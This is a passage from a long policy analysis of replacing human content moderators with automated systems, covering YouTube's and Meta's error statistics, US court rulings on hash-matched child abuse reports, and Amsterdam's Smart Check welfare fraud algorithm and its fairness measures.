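If everyone whose video YouTube wrongly removed appealed and won, only 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were wrong, and the switch produced 5.7 million more correct removals and 120,000 more wrong ones. If instead the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, half of all removals were wrong, and the switch produced 1.5 million more correct removals and 4.3 million more wrong ones. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the published figures are consistent with the switch being either excellent or terrible. To narrow the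 range, YouTube would have had to ask reviewers to check a random sample of removed videos.

YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy in order to miss fewer harmful videos, especially in violent extremism and child safety, where it thought misses would do the most damage. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. To make the extra mistakes easier to undo, YouTube put more staff on appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count against a channel) for videos no human had reviewed, unless it was very confident they broke the rules.

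YouTube compared its software with a much smaller team of reviewers, which would have left harmful videos up. It accepted that the software was in some cases less accurate than its reviewers, so a comparison with the full team could not have justified the switch. Comparing the software with a reduced team is reasonable in an emergency, but that comparison stops being relevant once the reviewers can come back.

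### Meta's test for replacing reviewers

Meta still had its reviewers when it announced in March 2026 that more advanced AI would take over much of their work, so it needed a different justification. Meta (2026) promised to deploy the new systems only once they "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement", and to then rely less on outside contractors. People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

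Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. This probably means that the experienced reviewers supply the reference labels and that Meta scores both the AI and its current methods against them, though Meta doesn't say so. That design would be sensible because the current methods would not automatically get a perfect score. However, the AI could never beat the experts on this test. It could only agree with them more often than ordinary reviewers do.

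Meta has moved quickly from human reviewers to language models. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times finding that the models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to raise that share to at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of 2026.

Meta has reported several results, with a variety of baselines.

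| Result | Baseline |
|---|---|
| 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, on average | Human reviewers |
| About twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with over 60% fewer mistakes | Human review teams |
| 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details stopped | No review team had caught them |
| User reports of fake accounts for the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | The period before the AI |
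| Views of adverts with scams and other serious violations down by 7% | The period before a broader test |

Only the top two rows compare the AI with human reviewers. The result on stolen logins has no comparison, and Meta does not report how many harmless messages or pages the system blocked. The last two rows usefully describe outcomes that users would notice, but scammers and impersonators may have changed their behaviour in the meantime.

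Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, an AI with Meta's average figures would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. On Meta's scale, that would spare many people a wrongful removal, but about one removal in twelve would still be wrong.

If the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts, the 10% figure means that the reviewers missed at least 9% of violations, because the AI cannot have found more than 100% of them. By the same reasoning, the reviewers missed at least half of the sexual solicitation. But if the AI looked at more posts than the reviewers had time for, it may be no better than they are at judging any particular post. Its advantage would then be speed, and hiring more reviewers could provide some of the same benefit.

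Meta has not published the samples behind these averages, the languages they covered, how severe the mistakes were or who set the reference labels. Severity matters because a mistake can hide a joke for an hour or close somebody's business. It is also unclear which model the figures describe. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), summarising the Financial Times report, says that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% to the Financial Times in June and to the Guardian in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". The two models may have performed equally well, or Meta may not have updated the numbers.

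### Meta's regular reports

Meta's regular reports offer a partly independent check on the claims, although Meta compiles those too. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to give the precision of Meta's removals, which was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. The rise on Instagram is what one would expect if the new models worked, but the figure covers all removals, including those by older software, and Meta doesn't break it down by method.

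Meta also said in 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This percentage makes its moderation look better than it is, just as accuracy did for the filters in the million-post example. 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million.

The best published evidence that the language models catch more is about nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. The prevalence of such content, or how common it remains, fell by nearly a third, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

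But the measurement may have changed as well. On Instagram, the prevalence of the same kind of content had appeared to rise in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to a change in how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. In the same document, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. That AI may share blind spots with the AI that moderates content, a risk that also applied to the model that graded Claude Code sessions. Prevalence would then seem to fall further than it has, unless people check a sample of the AI's labels.

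### How the average can improve while some users lose

Even if Meta's 13% is exactly right, some groups of users may face more mistakes than before. Suppose reviewers make 100,000 mistakes, mostly in widely spoken languages because most posts are in those languages.

| | Reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 90,000 | 72,000 | −20% |
| Less common languages | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
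| Total | 100,000 | 87,000 | −13% |

These numbers are invented, but some Meta employees describe a similar pattern. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their accounts to the Guardian from 25 November. They said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave up. They also described "skeleton teams", some with only half of their former staff, and said that it had become much harder to get a wrong decision fixed. Employees had made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June, saying that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked good enough measures of the models' performance. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, published by The Decoder, reports one insider's claim that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users.

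Meta rejects these criticisms. The employees were anonymous, gave no error counts, and had reason to dislike a system that was taking their colleagues' jobs. But they can see individual decisions that outsiders cannot, and two newspapers heard similar accounts five months apart. These accounts justify asking Meta for results by language. They can't show that the average is wrong, because a 13% improvement would still leave a huge number of mistakes for employees to notice.

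The older systems were also poor in some languages. According to leaked documents cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, which presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong. A language model could be bad at Arabic and still improve on that. Meta says its new AI works in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its previous systems covered about 80 languages. The same model could be a gain for speakers of a language the old systems did not cover, who had almost no safeguard before, and a loss for speakers of a language in which Meta employed good reviewers.

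*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an average that hides a problem. The researchers trained small classifiers to recognise hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Some classifiers learned from 3,800 comments labelled by paid crowdworkers, and others from nearly 25,000 labelled by a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen3.5. The researchers tested all the classifiers on comments that at least three people had labelled. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the crowdworkers' labels, and classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels scored better than those trained on the crowdworkers' in three of four designs.

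Yet when the comments were about border control, GPT-5.2 labelled them hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. Every language-model setup the researchers tried had the same fault, which had a negligible effect on the overall scores. If a platform acted on those labels, most users would see no difference, but people who criticised border policy without attacking immigrants would lose many more comments.

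When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall verdict, it also flagged too many comments about welfare and crime. They fixed most of this by asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those people negatively. People had trouble with the single question too, so some of the model's apparent weakness may come from a badly written rule, which a platform can correct without bringing back its reviewers.

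Measured accuracy also depends on who sets the labels. An expert who relabelled 120 of the study's test comments disagreed with the crowdworkers' majority verdict on about 12% of them. A 13% reduction in mistakes, say from 10% of verdicts to 8.7%, is a much smaller difference. Random disagreement would affect the AI and the reviewers about equally, so the comparison would still hold. But if Meta's experienced reviewers are consistently stricter than users or outside experts would be, an AI that learns to be equally strict will seem to improve.

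### Mistakes that the model is sure about

Meta's employees are supposed to handle the most nuanced cases. An obvious way to find these is to send people the model's least confident verdicts. This works only if the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on language-model labels make a larger share of their errors with high confidence. In classifiers trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a stated confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's. Taking the middle of each range, a classifier trained on human labels made about 205 errors on the test comments, 16 of them with high confidence. One trained on GPT-5.2's labels made about 185, 38 of them with high confidence. If reviewers corrected every error below the 90% line and saw none above it, the GPT-5.2-trained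 classifier would be left with more than twice as many errors as the human-trained one, despite making fewer at first.

Some of this difference may arise because the classifiers with language-model labels learned from over six times as many examples, which can make a classifier more confident whoever wrote the labels. According to heise, Meta's moderation models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers on appeals, so the result may not apply to them. Hu's tests are closer to Meta's situation because the language models in them made the moderation decisions themselves. Sending the least confident half of verdicts to people cut Gemma's error rate on the rest from 17% to 8%. For another small model, OLMo-2-7B, the error rate fell only from 32% to 25%. To find confident mistakes, a platform also has to give reviewers a random sample of confident verdicts.

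Hu's results also show the risk of replacing one model with another, as Meta did when it moved from Gemini to Muse Spark. Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model, flagged 85% of harmless items, including a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents, while OLMo's main error was missing harmful items. A version of the same Llama model with extra training in reasoning flagged only about 17% of harmless items, but its miss rate rose from 8% to 21%. These are small models and Meta's are far more capable, so error rates at Meta probably change less from one model to the next. Still, a test of one model is a poor guide to which mistakes its successor will make. Meta says that it tests every model before deployment, so it should already have the figures for Muse Spark.

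### The autumn 2026 elections

A three-month average can also hide a short spike in errors. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of false alarms on Meta's platforms for what the company called "a very brief period". If this lasted two days, it raised the quarter's total by only about 2%, but the effect on users would depend heavily on which two days they were.

On 17 October 2026 the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held a national day of action to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m., at the height of the events, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not get back into it for several hours after that. Meta first blamed unusually heavy activity. A day later it said its network security systems had detected someone using a Claude tool to read profiles and posts in intense bursts,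 and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. Meta apologised, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* reported that five Democratic senators and 14 state attorneys general demanded a fuller explanation.

Ten days later, Instagram suspended a page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, had set up to reach Latino voters. Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the page disappeared while Nixon's campaign was posting from a rally, a week before election day. It was back by early the next morning. Instagram's notice gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal. A six-month appeal period is generous for most users, but it is of little use to a candidate whose page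 will lose most of its value in a week.

In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, citing restrictions on sharing Lula's posts and an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". Meta staff acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not, according to a report in the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo cited by Wallace. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfairness too. Lula won the runoff on 25 October.

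Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's explanation. This doesn't quite follow, because a technical fault can easily hit one side harder without anyone at Meta intending it, for example if that side's supporters use a phrase that a model misreads. But the same point weakens Meta's defence. Meta told the Guardian that everyone is "subject to the same set of rules" and that claims of political bias are baseless, but identical rules can still produce very unequal errors. A campaign that loses its audience in the final weeks suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it.

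### Old software and new models

Meta uses many automated systems, and several of them long predate the change it announced in March, so not all of these cases count against the language models.

| Case | Cause according to Meta | Connection to the new language models |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrongful account bans reported by the New York Times in July | Older moderation tools | Meta says there is none |
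| No Kings account | Network security system | None shown |
| Angie Nixon's campaign page | Error in an automated system | Unknown |
| Restrictions on Lula's accounts | Technical errors | Unknown |
| Harmless posts that employees say Meta removed or hid | Meta rejects the criticism | Employees blame the models directly |

None of the named cases has a confirmed link to the new language models. The only direct accusations come from anonymous employees, who gave no figures. The autumn's events are therefore weak evidence that language models moderate worse than people, and some of them may support replacing the older tools sooner.

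These cases are more worrying as evidence about what happens when reviewers leave. The 13% figure compares language models with people, but a user whose account is banned by mistake by older software still needs somebody to reverse the decision. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, an automated system handled the appeal, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on such appeals. Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent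 identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

The problem seems to be common. Over 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for humans to review appeals. Michael McConnell is a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. He wrote that users with disabled accounts often can't appeal, or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable" (quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI*, 2026). Keeping enough people to decide appeals would probably cost far less than having them decide every case, since by YouTube's figures, people appealed against only 3% of removals.

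Cutting staff can also make later models look better by comparison. If teams have lost half their members, the remaining reviewers will have less time for each decision and will presumably make more mistakes, which lowers the baseline for the next model. YouTube lost its reviewers to a pandemic, but a company can create the same low baseline by cutting its own workforce. Meta could avoid this by continuing to compare new models with its reviewers' performance before the cuts.

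During elections, the remedy has to be fast. The 17 measures that Meta listed for the Brazilian court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The same rule for ordinary pages in Florida would have helped Nixon, whose page was down overnight. But the No Kings suspension lasted 90 minutes, so Meta could have met a two-hour deadline without restoring the account any sooner. For a small number of accounts, at times when an hour matters, a person would have to approve any restriction before it takes effect. A campaign account seized by hackers would then stay up a little longer.

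### Outside scrutiny and the Digital Services Act

The Oversight Board broadly supports the use of language models. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it listed potential benefits including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, better moderation in languages with little training data and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. It also warned of bias, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and uncertainty about how the systems behave in a crisis. It called for independent oversight and data that would let others assess performance. Meta has given the Board early access to the new system, but the access is confidential, so no one else can yet use it to check the 13%.

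An earlier paper, the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, warned companies against judging models by English tests, or by combined tests in which English is overrepresented. It also describes how Meta fixed an older failure, in which its software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it contained nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta improved the software's ability to detect such text. In one 30-day period in 2023, the software sent human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed.

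EFF is stricter. The first of its eight recommendations is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them, and another is that human moderators should decide appeals. It also wants regular audits for bias, with particular attention to less common languages and conflict zones. The rule against replacement is harder to defend in every case than the recommendation on appeals, which is easy to defend even if Meta's figures are accurate. If a language model made fewer mistakes than reviewers in a particular language, and its mistakes were no more serious or harder to reverse, keeping the reviewers in charge would lead to more of the wrongful removals that EFF wants to prevent. EFF's better argument is that nobody outside Meta can currently tell where a model meets these conditions.

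European law requires some of the necessary disclosure. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must publish moderation reports at least every six months. These must describe the automated tools a platform uses, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Platforms must also tell users whether automation played a part in a decision against them. They may not decide internal complaints solely by automated means, a rule that on its face should protect the Hansons in Portugal.

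The breakdown by language would show a pattern like the one in the invented table for official EU languages such as Maltese or Latvian, but it does not cover Arabic, Amharic or Swahili. Platforms also have to publish error rates only for their automated tools, so readers cannot use the reports to check whether the AI does better than human reviewers.

The Act doesn't define accuracy either. A platform could count a removal as wrong only if the user appealed and won. By that measure, YouTube's error rate in the spring of 2020 was 1.4%, in a quarter when half of all appeals succeeded. The measured error rate would fall whenever a platform made it harder to appeal. A regulator could prevent this by requiring platforms to have people recheck a random sample of decisions in each language, including posts that the AI left up. Platforms would also have to publish the results for the AI and for human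 reviewers on the same posts.

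## Reports of child abuse material: what human review did besides being accurate

A social network usually has nothing more to do after it removes an abusive comment, but American law requires it to report any sexual images of a child that it finds, and the report may lead police to somebody who is still abusing the child. Detectives need reports they can use, as well as correct ones. Human reviewers helped make reports usable in ways that counting their errors would not show.

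### From the platform to the police

A platform that learns of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but it does not have to search for such material. The Congressional Research Service (2022) describes NCMEC as a private nonprofit that receives government funding. NCMEC uses details such as the user's internet address to work out where they probably live, then forwards the report, called a CyberTip, to police there.

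Platforms use two kinds of software to find child abuse material. Hash matching looks for copies of known images. A trained employee looks at an image and decides that it is illegal, and software then turns the file into a hash, a short string of characters calculated from its data. If a later upload has a matching hash, the platform treats it as the same image. Classifiers judge images, videos or messages that nobody has reviewed, so they can find newly made material, which hash matching cannot. New material is the kind most likely to show a child in danger now. However, classifiers make errors of judgement that hash matching doesn't.

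If the employee was wrong about the original image, the hash-matching software will wrongly report every copy of it, which makes this a shared failure. The mistake could be hard to trace at Google, which, as far as court records show, keeps only the hashes.

Google sometimes has an employee open a matched file before reporting it and sometimes reports it unopened. Google states in each CyberTip whether an employee opened the file, and the difference can matter a great deal.

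### Why it matters whether anybody looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant to open someone's private files, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat the search without a warrant, as long as they don't go further than the company did.

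Two Supreme Court cases set the limits of this "private search" rule. In 1984 the court allowed a drug agent to inspect white powder that workers at a freight company had found in a damaged package, because there was a "virtual certainty" that the agent would learn nothing important that the workers hadn't already learned. In 1980 it had ruled against FBI agents who watched some misdelivered films. The recipient had read the explicit descriptions on the boxes but had not been able to view the films.

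The main dispute is whether a hash match is more like inspecting the powder or reading the box. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Judge Berzon, writing for the Ninth Circuit, concluded that it is more like reading the box. (The circuits are federal appeals courts, most of which cover a group of states.) Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to known images. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them, but an officer in San Diego did, without a warrant. He then described the images in detail to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home, where police found thousands more.

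The court held that the officer had gone further than Google in two ways. He learned what the images showed, while Google's report had given only a broad category, and he was the first person to open Wilson's copies. An employee had earlier viewed somebody else's copy, but the court held that this did not reduce Wilson's right to privacy. The court threw out the evidence and vacated the conviction, although a California state court had approved the same search a year earlier. By the time of the case, the San Diego task force had started getting warrants for files that the company had not viewed.

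The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in July 2026. In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), Judge Newsom argues that a hash is nothing like a label on a box, because software calculates it from the same data that produces the picture. He adds that a computer comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them, and cites estimates of the chance of a false match ranging from one in a billion to one in nine quintillion.

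These estimates apply to hashes that change whenever anyone alters the file. In another case, a Google employee stated that its system finds "exact or very similar" images, so some matches may not be identical copies. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Judge Thacker, writing for the Fourth Circuit, rejected a lower court's finding that Google's matching was "exceedingly reliable", because the government had offered no evidence for it. The government's lawyer cited the nine quintillion figure at the hearing, then admitted that no expert had testified to it. In *Brillhart*, witnesses had testified about hashes and nobody contradicted them. The two appeals courts treated the reliability of Google's software very differently within four months, partly because they had different evidence.

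Better evidence would not have changed the result in *Lowers*, though. Thacker compares a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police need a warrant to open however strongly they suspect what is inside. On this view, police would need a warrant even if hash matches were always right. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit likewise found in 2024 that a match may well justify a warrant but cannot replace one. The software's accuracy is central to the *Brillhart* approach, while *Wilson*, *Lowers* and *Maher* require that a person has opened the file.

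| Court, with a state it covers | May police open a matched file that nobody at the company opened? |
|---|---|
| Fifth (Texas), Sixth (Ohio), Eleventh (Florida) | Yes |
| Second (New York), Fourth (Virginia), Ninth (California) | Only with a warrant |
| Seventh (Illinois) | Yes, if the user accepted terms that let the company review and disclose files |
| District of Columbia | Undecided |

Judge Easterbrook set out the Seventh Circuit's position in *United States v. Blocker* (2026), a case about files stored on Dropbox. That position may not last, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location data from Google. Blocker's lawyers, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that it follows from *Chatrie* that people do not give up their rights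 against the police by accepting a company's terms of service.

Wisconsin's highest court added to the mixed rulings in January 2026, when it held that police could watch a Snapchat video that software had flagged, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the request for the justices' conference on 28 September. The US Supreme Court has not yet decided what a hash match allows police to do.

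A prosecution can still succeed after police open a file unlawfully. Nico Lowers's conviction stood because officers found the evidence against him months later, after several intervening steps. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld the use of evidence because a magistrate had later authorised police to open the files. The rule probably hinders investigators more through time spent on warrants than through lost convictions.

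### New images and classifiers

These disputes about hash matching all concern images that an employee had seen at some point. When a classifier flags a new image and the platform reports it unopened, no employee has seen any copy. Newsom expressly leaves open whether a private search has to involve a person.

The reasoning in *Brillhart* is hard to extend to classifiers because it depends on near-certainty that police will find what the company said was there. A classifier that is right nine times in ten falls far short of that. Courts that require a warrant for a hash match would almost certainly require one for a file that a classifier flagged.

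Getting the warrant may also be harder. After a hash match, an officer can tell the judge that a trained reviewer once looked at this image and put it in a particular category. If a classifier flagged the image, the officer can say only that a model gave it a high score, and would have to ask the company how often such scores are right. A human reviewer can solve both problems by writing one sentence about what the image shows. Police can then quote that sentence to a judge or, in most cases, open the file without a warrant.

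No accuracy test would detect this benefit. A reviewer who opens every file the software flags and always agrees with it adds nothing in a paired comparison, so cutting the role looks like an obvious saving. Yet in New York, Virginia or California, police would need a warrant for every report without that reviewer's work.

### The "junk" reports

In February 2026, American investigators said in testimony and interviews that many of the reports they received from Meta were "junk". Some were about content that was not criminal, and others lacked the evidence police needed to pursue them.

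A model can apply a platform's rules correctly and still produce a report that police can't act on, because platforms ban plenty of material that isn't criminal. Reporting law also encourages companies to report when in doubt. Thacker reads the duty to report "apparent" offences as covering even debatable material, and a company that knowingly fails to report can face a fine, whereas an unnecessary report has little consequence for it. Both points are a fair defence of Meta, and they would apply just as well if people made every decision.

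Congress also widened the reporting duty in 2024, when the REPORT Act required platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking as well as abusive images. The Act also raised the fines for failing to report. Evidence of enticement often consists of messages, which can be much harder to judge than images. The law would have increased both the number of reports and the share of doubtful ones even if no platform had changed its software.

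Even when software identifies abuse material correctly, its report may lack evidence that police need. This problem predates the latest models. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, which summarises an earlier Guardian article, reports that automated tips often lacked the specific information needed for a warrant. Getting a warrant could take days or weeks, and overburdened police did not follow up on many tips.

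There is no sound basis here for attributing any particular percentage of the junk reports to AI. According to the same article, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp produced more than 27 million of the 32 million reports that NCMEC received in 2022, or 84%. That figure is Meta's share of all reports, and it doesn't show how many came from classifiers, hash matching or people, or how many were useless. A sample of reports could provide a basis for an estimate if it recorded what flagged each item, whether anybody opened it and what police could do with it. CyberTips already record whether an employee opened the files.

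The investigators spoke a month before Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its reviewers' work, so their complaints are weak evidence about the newer models. They are still a good reason to ask what happens to reports when reviewers leave. We wouldn't know that even if Meta is right that its models make fewer mistakes than reviewers.

### Counting errors and counting cases

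Suppose a platform should be sending 10,000 reports a month. Its reviewers open everything they report, but they have time to find only 6,000 of the real cases, and they also send 600 reports about legal content. A new classifier, used without reviewers, finds 9,000 real cases and sends 900 reports about legal content. About 91% of reports are correct under either system, but the classifier misses only 10% of real cases while the reviewers miss 40%, so it is clearly better at the platform.

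Now suppose police have 4,000 hours a month for these reports. They take half an hour to assess a report that somebody at the company has viewed, and two hours to assess an unviewed one because they have to apply for a warrant.

| | Reviewers | Classifier alone | Classifier, then a person opens each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases reported | 6,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| All reports | 6,600 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
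| Reports police can assess | 6,600 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Real cases police reach | 6,000 | about 1,800 | about 7,300 |

For the police, the classifier alone is much the worst of the three options, even though it reports 50% more cases than the reviewers. It would match the reviewers only if needing a warrant added no more than about six minutes to each report. In the last column, a person opens the files but rejects none of them, so the whole improvement comes from the legal effect of a person having looked. At a minute per report, this review takes 165 hours and saves police up to an hour and a half on each report they assess.

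The figures are invented, and the result depends on where the users live. If the new software were a better hash-matching system and all the users were in Texas, police would need no warrants and would reach about 7,300 real cases without anyone at the company viewing the files. The example also assumes that police take reports in no particular order. Investigators who could pick out the most urgent reports would lose less, but picking them out is difficult when nobody has described what the files contain.

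The police count also omits the 4,000 real cases that the reviewers in the example never find. That material stays online, and no detective knows about it. Police can at least return to one of the classifier's unread reports if the same user comes up again. Slow reviewers kept the police queue manageable by limiting how many reports reached it, but some of the real cases they held back were never counted.

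Human review doesn't guarantee a prompt investigation either. In the *Lowers* case, Google's reviewers opened 31 of the 156 files they reported, and NCMEC staff viewed the same 31. A sheriff's office in Virginia then left the report untouched for about half a year before discovering that the address was in another city. When the report reached a detective there, she opened three files that nobody had viewed. She would not have needed a warrant if she had chosen from the 31.

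That case suggests having reviewers open a few files in each report instead of checking everything. Police could then lawfully look at those files straight away and use a description of them to seek a warrant for the rest. Somebody at the company would still have to look at images of child abuse. The Oversight Board counts sparing reviewers such material among the benefits of AI moderation, and opening only a few files per report would keep much of that benefit.

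## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam: an algorithm against caseworkers

Welfare offices, like the police, have to choose which cases to investigate, and some of the people they choose have done nothing wrong. In Amsterdam, investigators can demand a benefit applicant's bank statements, summon them to city hall and sometimes visit their home without warning. Meanwhile, payments the applicant badly needs may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

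In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out the applications worth investigating. The same year, a national scandal broke over an algorithm the Dutch government had used to look for childcare benefit fraud. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam wanted to avoid anything similar. Its internal documents set out three aims, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. The model should lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share of them ending in rejection. It should also avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city wanted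 to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to about 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

### How Smart Check worked

Under the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that scores each input separately and adds up the results, so staff can see what made a total high. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

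A flag did not lead to automatic rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the application really needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third, from another department, would make the final decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Most of these presumably concerned people whom somebody had already found suspicious, so the model could learn which suspicions tended to be right but had little chance to learn about problems that caseworkers routinely overlooked. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that if caseworkers had judged one ethnic group too harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

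More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the scores are misleading. Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation when half of all applications do. The odds are then 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of applications deserve investigation and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.10, which is a chance of about 9%. The true figure would be lower, because many of the 7% that caseworkers flagged turned out to be fine.

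### The test without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined only the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. This resembled shadow running, though it was retrospective, and it let the city find faults before they could hurt anyone. But for the applications the model did not flag, the reference label came from the caseworkers' own judgement, so the test could not reveal a problem that both the caseworkers and the model had missed.

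The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly selected men 14% more often than women.

The city then measured the bias of its caseworkers too, which is unusual. They had the opposite biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall. If the city hadn't measured its caseworkers' bias, it would have known that the model was unfair to migrants but not that switching to it would make things worse for them.

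### Three ways to count wrongly flagged people

These comparisons depend on what counts as equal treatment. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) recommends asking whether a system helps people or punishes them. A system that hands out subsidies does harm when it overlooks someone who qualifies, so its designers should compare how often it does this in each group. An investigation harms the person investigated, so the designers of a fraud model should compare false alarms between groups. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's data scientists had reasoned similarly about an earlier model, because they thought officials should burden citizens with investigations only when necessary.

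For Smart Check, the city divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the size of the whole group. It could instead have used the false-alarm rate, which divides that number by the number of people in the group whose applications were fine, or the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong (100% minus precision). Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that are equivalent to the following numbers per 1,000 applicants.

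| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Applications that were fine | 530 | 403 |
| City's measure (wrongly flagged, out of everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-alarm rate (out of those whose applications were fine) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

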